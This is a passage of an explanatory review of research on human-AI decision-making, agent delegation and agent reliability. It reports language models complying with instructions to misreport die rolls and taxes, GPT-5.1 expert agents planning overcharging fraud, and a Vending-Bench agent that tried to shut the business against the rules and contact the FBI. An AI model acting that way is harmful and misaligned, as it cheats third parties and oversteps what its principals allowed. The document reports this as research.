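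Telling the model to think differently from people did not reliably help. Only one of 12 pairings of prompt and task made the correlation negative. That pairing used a prompt for contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments. Combining the model's forecasts with people's then cut the error by about 6%, even though the model's own forecasts became less accurate. Byun and Wilder therefore suggest training models to provide information that people lack.

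### Dividing the work

One remedy is to give each case to whoever handles that kind better, so there are no disagreements to settle. Suppose the model is confident in 70 of the 100 cases from the first example and not in the other 30. The model gets 67 of the 70 right and 23 of the 30, while the person gets 55 and 25. Alone, the model still scores 90 and the person 80, but if the model decides the 70 cases and the person decides the 30, together they score 92. This works only if the person is better on the cases the model hands over, and if the model's confidence identifies those cases.

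The evidence for dividing the work comes mainly from comparisons between studies, so the link in the 2026 meta-analysis could reflect other features of the experiments that divided it. Only three experiments in the 2024 data assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average g for synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a loss or a large gain.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, has proposed dividing the reading of scans between AI and clinicians. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes his team's randomized study of 227 radiologists, which used an image-reading system rather than a language model. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its assistance did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar suggests that the AI read the cases it is confident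 about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

### Outcome feedback

People can't learn when to overrule a model if they never find out the right answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases without practice or feedback.

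| Condition | Average g for synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern makes sense, because feedback lets people check whether convincing explanations tend to come with right answers. But none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback, so the studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or more motivated people. The direction of the result did stay the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for other recorded features one at a time. Both positive averages are also compatible with no synergy.

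Feedback isn't always available. A forecaster may learn the result the next day, while a doctor may never find out whether a rejected treatment would have worked.

### Explanations

Park and colleagues cited research in which explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and citations may have the same effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted the model's correct advice 77% of the time when a citation supported it, compared with 34% without one. But physicians who were initially right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it did not.

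At those rates, the person would settle about 13 of the 20 disagreements in the first example correctly with citations and about 10 without. The pair would score about 88 with citations and 85 without, between the person's 80 and the model's 90. The citations might not be the only reason the physicians' choices differed, because answers with supporting citations may be more plausible in general.

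Experiments that varied the explanation have had mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the format of a model's advice strongly affected physicians reading radiology cases, but neither the model's standard output nor a list of possible diagnoses was a statistically significant improvement over no advice. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

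### Showing only some of the analysis

The remedy with the best experimental evidence is choosing which explanations people see. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, asked online participants to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. A conventional prediction program recommended answers, which were correct 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 then commented on each fact in the person's profile, such as their education or the type of criminal charge.

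Showing all the comments at once or one by one in random order did not significantly improve decisions. The researchers then used data from earlier participants to build software that chose which comments to show. The software predicted what a person would have answered alone and combined that with the program's recommendation to set a target answer. It showed the comments most likely to move the person towards the target and stopped when more comments were unlikely to help.

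In a new experiment with 844 people across the two tasks, this selection made participants more accurate than showing comments at random or showing all of them in most comparisons. It also reduced overreliance on the program in both tasks. On income, participants who saw the selected comments were more accurate than those who saw only the program's recommendation, but Li and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over that group for reoffending. Selection reduced the number of comments per income case from five to about three. The selected comments still led to better results in a follow-up experiment that showed every group a similar number, so the gain didn't come just from having less to read.

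The reported comparisons are between groups of people, so they show that selection improves assisted decisions but don't establish synergy. Li and colleagues warn that the same software could steer people towards any answer its operator wanted, such as harsher judgements of one group of defendants. The researchers picked the target because, in their tests, combined answers were more accurate than those of either people or the program. An operator who cared only about accuracy could therefore use the combined answer directly, which raises the question of why a person should make the final choice.

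## Delegating a choice to a model

When a person delegates a choice to a model, the model decides and the person bears the consequences. The person gives up the chance to reject the model's proposal, which they would have if it were only assisting them. Economists have long studied the same arrangement between people. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) quotes Stephen Ross's 1973 definition, in which one party, the agent, acts for or on behalf of another, the principal. A homeowner who hires an estate agent is a principal, and so is someone who tells a model to book a flight.

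People who delegate to a human agent usually worry that the agent has interests of its own. An estate agent on a 2% commission earns only $200 more by holding out for an extra $10,000, and so may prefer a quick sale. A model earns no commission but can still choose badly for its principal. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) argue that this happens because principals find it hard to put their preferences into words. For example, a traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but never ruled out.

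An agent can follow an instruction too literally, or it can misread it, for instance by taking 3/4 to mean 4 March when the traveller meant 3 April. It can also fill a gap in the instruction with its own tendencies. If the traveller hasn't said how much a tight connection matters, the agent has to apply some attitude to risk, and models differ widely in theirs. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports systematic biases across models in a simulated market for restaurants and contractors.

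A clarifying question can prevent a misreading, but no prompt can cover every situation that might arise. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) therefore compare a prompt to what economists call an incomplete contract, which has the same limit.

### Describing a preference or showing it

Ellis and Huang tested whether people do better by describing what they want to an agent or by showing it their earlier choices. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026 and analysed the results of 267. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt explaining how an agent should choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt.

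The researchers then set up two agents for each person, both using Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on. One received the person's 13 choices and the other the person's prompt. Each agent predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs, and the match rate is the share an agent got right. People had reason to write a useful prompt, because an agent's choice could determine their bonus.

| What the agent received | Average match rate |
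|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over prompts is statistically clear but small, less than half a decision out of 13. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the person, though, the prompt added six points and the choices added nine.

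Two choices were enough to match the average prompt, provided they came from informative pairs of lotteries. Easy pairs revealed little because one lottery was better in every respect or had a much higher expected value, so most people chose alike. The informative pairs were either hard, with closer expected values, or "behavioural", which tested for known departures from expected utility.

A difference on the easy pairs is also lost in the average, and it could matter more because mistakes on these pairs tend to be the serious ones. The agent with the choices matched the person 99% of the time on these pairs and the agent with the prompt 95%, so the prompt led to about five times as many mismatches.

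A standard economic formula with one parameter for risk aversion, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, so Claude used the choices about as well as a conventional method could. Some of the remaining mismatches may be unavoidable, since people often choose differently when they face the same gamble twice.

The prompts people wrote did worse mainly because they left things out. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for those Claude wrote from the same choices. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people. Claude's prompts did almost as well as the choices themselves, so a written prompt can convey the information. A practical compromise would be to let a model draft the description from a few choices and have the person correct it, though Ellis and Huang did not test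 this.

People whose preferences are hardest to describe gained most from showing their choices. In one set of behavioural questions, a person first chooses between a smaller prize for certain and an 80% chance of a larger one. A later question divides both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger one. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the smaller prize in the first question should also prefer it in the second, but many people switch. Each person had four opportunities to make this general kind of reversal. Each reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. The two agents did about equally well for people who made no reversals.

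The agent based on people's choices did better for 46% of them, the agent based on prompts did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When people had to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance. They mostly picked the agent they expected to do better, but those expectations were often wrong.

The main results were similar when the researchers replaced Claude with GPT-5.4. The models differed when an agent had both the prompt and the choices and these pointed to different lotteries. In these cases, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time, so the same instructions and history can lead to different decisions depending on the model.

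The result may not extend far beyond gambles. In the kidney study described earlier, GPT-4o became slightly worse at predicting a person's moral choices after seeing 20 of them. It is an older model, and patients differ in more ways than lotteries do. A traveller's past bookings may also reflect a tighter budget or an employer's rules, so an agent that copies them could repeat choices the traveller never liked.

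### Differences between principals

Imas and colleagues used a used-car negotiation to test whether people who bargain through the same model get similar deals. Participants wrote instructions for one agent to buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and another to sell one, and these agents then negotiated with other participants' agents over several rounds. If the agents failed to agree on a price, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could go to a dealer and pay $22,000. At a price of $21,000, the seller would therefore gain $3,000 and the buyer $1,000.

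The participants' bonuses depended on these gains, so they all had the same goal. Differences in taste, such as one person caring more about the car's colour, could not explain differences in results. Participants could also run practice negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their instructions.

The results still varied widely. Many negotiations ended in an even split, and many ended without a deal. *Agentic Interactions* reports that outcomes were, if anything, more spread out than when people negotiated with each other in the same setting. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about who wrote their instructions. Gender and personality predicted results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people.

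The content of the prompts, converted into lists of numbers that represent meaning, explained 63%. Much of what made a prompt effective was therefore unrelated to the traits the researchers had measured. Imas and colleagues call the ability to write effective prompts "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality. Someone who bargains badly in person might do well through an agent, and vice versa.

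Using a better model made little difference in their experiment. Project Deal, an Anthropic test in which agents traded on behalf of employees, provides some contrary evidence. According to Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, agents using the larger Opus model earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase than those using the smaller Haiku. Both findings can hold if a better model helps everyone a little without narrowing the gap in results between good and bad instructions.

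### Cheating through an agent

The mistakes described so far hurt the agent's principal. An agent can also serve its principal well at someone else's expense. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a task in which people saw ten die rolls and were paid one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

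In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The machines were simple programs rather than language models, and people instructed them in one of three ways. The table shows how many people chose honest reporting.

| How the rolls were reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| By the person | 95% |
| By a machine, with a rule for each number ("if 2, report 2") | about 75% |
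| By a machine, trained on a set of examples the person picked | about 50% |
| By a machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that cheating is morally easier when people can turn a dial towards profit and leave the machine to work out how to get there than when they have to spell out the lie in a rule such as "if 2, report 6". Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which probably exaggerates the last figure. The main findings held, however, when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of the categories, and again in a second study of 801 people, where delegation was optional and about half chose it.

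The third study was the first to use language models. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they asked machines for no more cheating than they asked humans for.

When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. About half of the human agents reported honestly instead, although they would have earned more by complying. The difference remained when humans received the instructions meant for machines and vice versa.

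A fourth study used a tax task instead of a die roll. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned $1 could keep an extra 35 cents, at the charity's expense, by declaring nothing. People wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare slightly less, 82.9%. The models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the die and tax tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating.

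The researchers then tested three warnings to stop the models from cheating. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second was a statement that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and the third was an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message. In the die task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it received. The three other models mostly kept cheating, except when the ban came at the end of the user's message. The ban in that position also worked best in the tax task, where most of the other warnings helped too.

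The safeguard that worked is awkward to use because whoever deploys the model has to name the specific form of cheating in advance. A general-purpose assistant would need thousands of these warnings, but an agent that only files expense claims needs a few, which the company's software can add to every message automatically, as the researchers' software did. The tested models are now old, and the study provides no evidence about later ones. It would be wrong to assume that they are better, because GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded less to the warnings than the earlier GPT-4 had.

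People also use human agents to avoid dirty work. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people tended to choose the human agent who would give the least to others. Models differ from human agents in how often they refuse and how cheaply anyone can hire them. In the third and fourth studies, 74% of people said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

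### How the other side reacts

Delegation also changes how other people treat the person who delegates. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five two-player games for money. In some rounds, ChatGPT decided for the partner, but the partner still received the payoff, so anyone who treated the model badly reduced a person's earnings.

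They treated it somewhat worse all the same:

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates when cooperation is best if both do it | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular of five options, to match the partner | 69% | 60% |
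| Amount offered to the partner, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, which reduces what its principal earns. Each player earned 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 8 and the other player earned 1. ChatGPT's principal would therefore earn an average of 3.24 against people who cooperate 56% of the time, and 2.96 against people who cooperate 49% of the time.

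The model's own choice reduced the principal's earnings far more than the other player's reaction did. Defecting against the same people would have earned the principal about 5.45. ChatGPT's instructions did not settle the choice, so it followed its own tendency to be generous, which mostly benefited the other player. Some principals would have wanted that. Cooperation also raised the two players' combined earnings, so the lower trust did not make AI involvement harmful overall in this game. AI involvement did lower earnings in the matching game, because ChatGPT rarely picked the option most people picked.

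Participants who didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved as if they faced a person, and the payoff loss disappeared. This happened even though they expected others to delegate and 41% of decisions went to the model, compared with 38% when delegation was visible. Someone who delegates therefore has a reason to hide the use of AI, which is hard to detect. Independent raters who saw a human choice and a ChatGPT choice side by side could tell them apart better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma. They did better in most games when they could also read the written reasons.

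People could personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, but this did not restore the other players' trust. The study used an early version of ChatGPT and one-off games without feedback, so people could not learn that the model was cooperative.

A later experiment suggests the reaction depends on how the agent behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people cooperated with fair-minded agents about as much as with other people, whether or not they knew the agents were machines. Unlike the agents in the study by Dvorak and colleagues, these agents could talk to their partners before playing.

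### Experts with a stated objective

A mechanic who says a car needs a new gearbox knows more than the driver, who may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether the old one could have been repaired. Economists call such services credence goods. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers sell them too, and as models take over parts of this work, the customer has to judge a model that acts on the seller's behalf.

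Two studies used the same laboratory version of this market, with four experts and four customers. Each customer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and the expert knows which. Solving it is worth 10 to the customer. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. Customers who stay out of the market get 1.6.

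If every expert is honest, each customer served adds an average of 6 to the market's total income (the 10 minus an average treatment cost of 4). But an expert who cares only about profit will always use the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers who expect this will value a visit at 5 minus the higher price. With whole-number prices, they should come only if that price is 3 or less, and a visit then adds only 3 to the total.

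In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used copies of GPT-5.1 as both the experts and the customers in this market. One sentence in the experts' prompt set their objective as the expert's own payoff, fairness between expert and customer, or the total payoff of both. A fourth version of the prompt gave no objective.

In single rounds without any rules against fraud, the experts with no stated objective behaved like the selfish ones. They always planned to use the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Experts told to care about fairness or the total rarely planned any fraud. So GPT-5.1 acted selfishly when it was given no objective, whereas the early ChatGPT had acted generously in the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt told GPT-5.1 to act as a participant and find a strategy for the game, which may have led it to play to win. Even so, a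 seller who doesn't state an objective can't assume that the agent will be honest.

The customers' agents were no better at protecting their principals. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all the agents started buying, but they focused on how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave the expert. When customers could recognise individual selfish experts from earlier rounds, which should have helped them avoid cheats, they earned a total of $55, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market for all 16 rounds.

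Asking experts to maximise the total payoff produced honest service and full participation, but at prices so low that the experts lost money. No real business would use that instruction for long. The fairness objective was closer to one a seller could accept, although it led to some expensive treatments that were unnecessary.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with human participants, in which the experts could let a language model choose their prices and treatments. Most did, and more did so when they could choose the model's objective. The two most popular objectives by far were to maximize the total payoff and to maximize the expert's own payoff. When customers could see which objective an expert had chosen, experts who chose the total payoff won most of the business from those who chose their own payoff and those who didn't delegate,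 and the market worked better than one without language models. The improvement disappeared when customers couldn't see the objective.

This seems to contradict Dvorak and colleagues, who found that openness about AI reduced payoffs. But their participants learned only that a model was deciding, while Erlei's customers also learned what goal it had been given. Setting a broad goal made cheating easier with the profit dial, where nobody else saw the setting, but it made honesty profitable when Erlei's customers could see the goal and go elsewhere.

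Customers can't inspect the intention behind a human expert's promise to be honest, but an agent's objective is written down, so a seller can disclose it and be held to it. Outside a laboratory, this works only if customers know that the agent actually uses the disclosed objective. Erlei suggests that some regulation may be necessary, since customers would otherwise have to trust that the seller's disclosure is true.

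### When delegation is worth it

The simplest benefit of delegating is the effort it saves. The earlier rule for referring uncertain cases to a person applies in reverse: delegation is worthwhile when the expected cost of the agent choosing differently is less than the cost of deciding personally. Suppose comparing energy tariffs takes an evening that someone values at $20. If an agent disagreed with that person 26% of the time, as the better agent did in the lottery experiment, delegation would be worthwhile as long as a disagreement cost less than about $77 on average. A disagreement would usually cost less than that for a tariff the customer can change next month. It might cost more for a nonrefundable ticket to Washington, so it makes sense to let the agent search freely and ask before buying.

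Participants in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) liked the idea of an agent that would deal with energy tariffs, which one of them could not understand. At first, they all wanted it to advise them and act only with explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more freedom as it earned their trust. Giving permission takes up some of the time that delegation was meant to save, and it protects people less than it appears to if they approve whatever the agent suggests.

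Without an agent, a company may not make some decisions at all. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that agents let firms bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a human negotiator's time. Even a mediocre agent could bring in money the firm would otherwise miss. The paper also notes that systematic errors grow along with the gains. An agent that concedes 1% too much costs the firm $100 on a $10,000 contract, which nobody would notice, but $200,000 across 2,000 such contracts.

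Delegation can also help when the rules make truthful reporting the best strategy but people don't realize it. Some school-admission systems ask families to rank schools, then assign places by a procedure in which nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking. Families often misreport anyway because they distrust the system or try to outsmart it. Hoshino and colleagues found that language-model agents gave true rankings much more often than people had in comparable experiments. Such procedures also generally produced more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation between the agents. But the agents did not always rank more truthfully under one procedure that rules out gains from misreporting than under another that doesn't. Delegation also still depends on the family conveying its true ranking to the agent.

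Participants in the energy study were also wary of an agent provided by an energy company, which profits when customers choose an expensive tariff. Such an agent has two principals, the company and the customer, with opposing interests. Even a customer who writes a perfect prompt can't see the company's system prompt.

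## Reliability when models act alone over many steps

An agent that books a trip has to search for flights, compare fares, fill in forms and pay, and one wrong step can spoil the result. Most published scores for agents give only average accuracy, the share of tasks completed, not how the failures are distributed. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of an airline's customer requests. One always fails on the same kinds of request, such as group bookings, so the airline can send those to its staff. The other fails on a different fifth of the requests every day, so the airline doesn't know which results to check.

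### How errors compound

If a task needs n steps, every step must be right and each one succeeds with probability p, then

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task 82% of the time. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the task only 36% of the time. To complete 90% of its 20-step tasks, an agent would need to get 99.5% of its steps right, and to complete 99% of them it would need 99.95%.

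The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Real errors tend to cluster. For example, an agent might misread the task in 5% of runs, get every step of those runs wrong and make no other mistakes. It would get 95% of its steps right, like the agent in the second example, but it would complete 95% of its tasks instead of 36%.

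The formula also applies only if mistakes are final, but an agent can often notice and fix an error. If an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong but repairs four in five of those errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate is 1%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Revising can also introduce errors. If the agent also spoils 1% of the steps it had got right, its success rate falls to about 67%.

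Agents can complete increasingly long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes this mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a simulated business in which an early mistake can grow. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and had to order stock, set prices and keep a vending machine filled. Every step was easy, but a full run could take more than 20 million tokens. The table shows the final value of cash and stock for the two best models, over five runs each, and for one person who played once.

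| Player | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person | $844 | – |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In one failed run, it assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. The failures had no clear link to when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory probably didn't cause them. An owner who saw only the average wouldn't have known that a run could fail this way, although these models are old and the human benchmark was only one person.

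### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain.

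| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use each kind of action about equally often | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and similar quantities are | 0.68–0.81 |
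| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Share of accuracy kept when data formats and tool interfaces change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Share of accuracy kept when the instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
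| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. An agent can therefore be consistent by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 16.7% of tasks, but its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than ten other agents'. Five runs are also too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent with a 50% chance of success in every run would average about 0.2 instead of 0, because some tasks would have the same result in four or all five runs by luck.

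In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give a range of 30% to 75% for this metric. That range predates a correction to the original formula, which gave 0 to any task with mixed results.

The overall score is

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency is the average of three parts (outcomes, actions and resources), and the two action metrics together count as one part. Robustness is the average of its three metrics. Predictability is the Brier metric alone, because it already covers the other two predictability metrics. The tracker's top agent scores 0.82 for consistency, 0.84 for predictability and 0.94 for robustness, which average to 0.87.

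Safety has a separate formula:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 2% of tasks scores 0.995, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 0.5% of tasks, though a company might accept only the first agent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score for a similar reason, since averaging it with the other dimensions could hide rare disasters.

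### Results for 15 models

The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, work with files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The researchers kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

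Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, introduced tool faults and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used GPT-4o to check the record for violations.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In late November 2026 the tracker still listed these 15 and had no results for Claude Opus 4.8.

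Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Part of that contrast comes from how the reliability score is calculated. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and compares each agent with its own normal performance, so even the agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.92 on robustness. The individual metrics are more informative than the total.

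Agents usually chose the same kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, though their gain in reliability was smaller than their gain in accuracy.

Most agents coped well with tool faults but varied widely in how well they handled reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but the fault test was mild. Their software introduced a fault in 20% of tool calls, and about nine in ten of those faults cleared within three automatic retries, so only about 2% of calls ended in a lasting failure.

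Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely than older models' did, but it was less useful for predicting which tasks they would fail. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could improve their accuracy even modestly by skipping the tasks they were least sure of. For most other models, skipping tasks by confidence was no better than skipping them at random, so an airline could not have used their confidence to decide which refunds to check.

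Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but nine of the 15 agents in the tracker score below 0.5 for harm severity, which means their violations were on average worse than "medium". These ratings depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which may be wrong.

The study used one software framework for each set of tasks, and other frameworks could give different results. It also ran the agents at temperature 0, which removes one source of variation, so agents running at higher temperatures may be less consistent than those tested.

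In their plain-language account, Rabanser and colleagues accept that high enough accuracy would in principle make agents reliable, because an agent that never fails is also consistent and predictable. But they estimate that high-stakes work without supervision would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They expect progress to be slower than a straight line through their results, which would reach perfect reliability in three years, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

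### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks an agent can complete. A task's length is how long people with relevant skills take to do it, not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed four times in five.

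In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its figures with a new set of tasks and put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14 hours 30 minutes at 50%, but only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Raising its success rate from 50% to 80% therefore means giving it tasks about a fourteenth as long. A later estimate lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 12 hours.

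These figures also help check the compounding formula. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 4 hours 40 minutes for Opus 4.6. The measured 80% horizon is much shorter, so the agent must fail many fairly short tasks and complete some very long ones, which makes a task's length alone a poor guide to whether the agent will succeed.

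METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a fixed proportion, about 30% for the February figures. Extending that curve gives a horizon of about 14 minutes at 90% reliability and about 9 seconds at 99%. Both are extrapolations, and the curve may well have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

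The longest time horizon estimates are the least certain. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, was "at least 16 hours", and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Part of the uncertainty comes from the figures for how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those figures, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is more certain than any single estimate, because the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

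In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but results were weaker on tasks that need judgement.

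Ordinary work may be harder than any of these tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A gap between tests and real work is plausible because real tasks often have unclear goals and no automatic test of success. The size of the gap depends on how OpenAI sampled and graded the work, and four months of data from one company are weak evidence for a trend.

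### Two research projects

Agents correct mistakes more easily when they get a sign that something is wrong, such as the error message from a crashed program. A badly chosen research plan produces no such message. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that involved both kinds of mistake.

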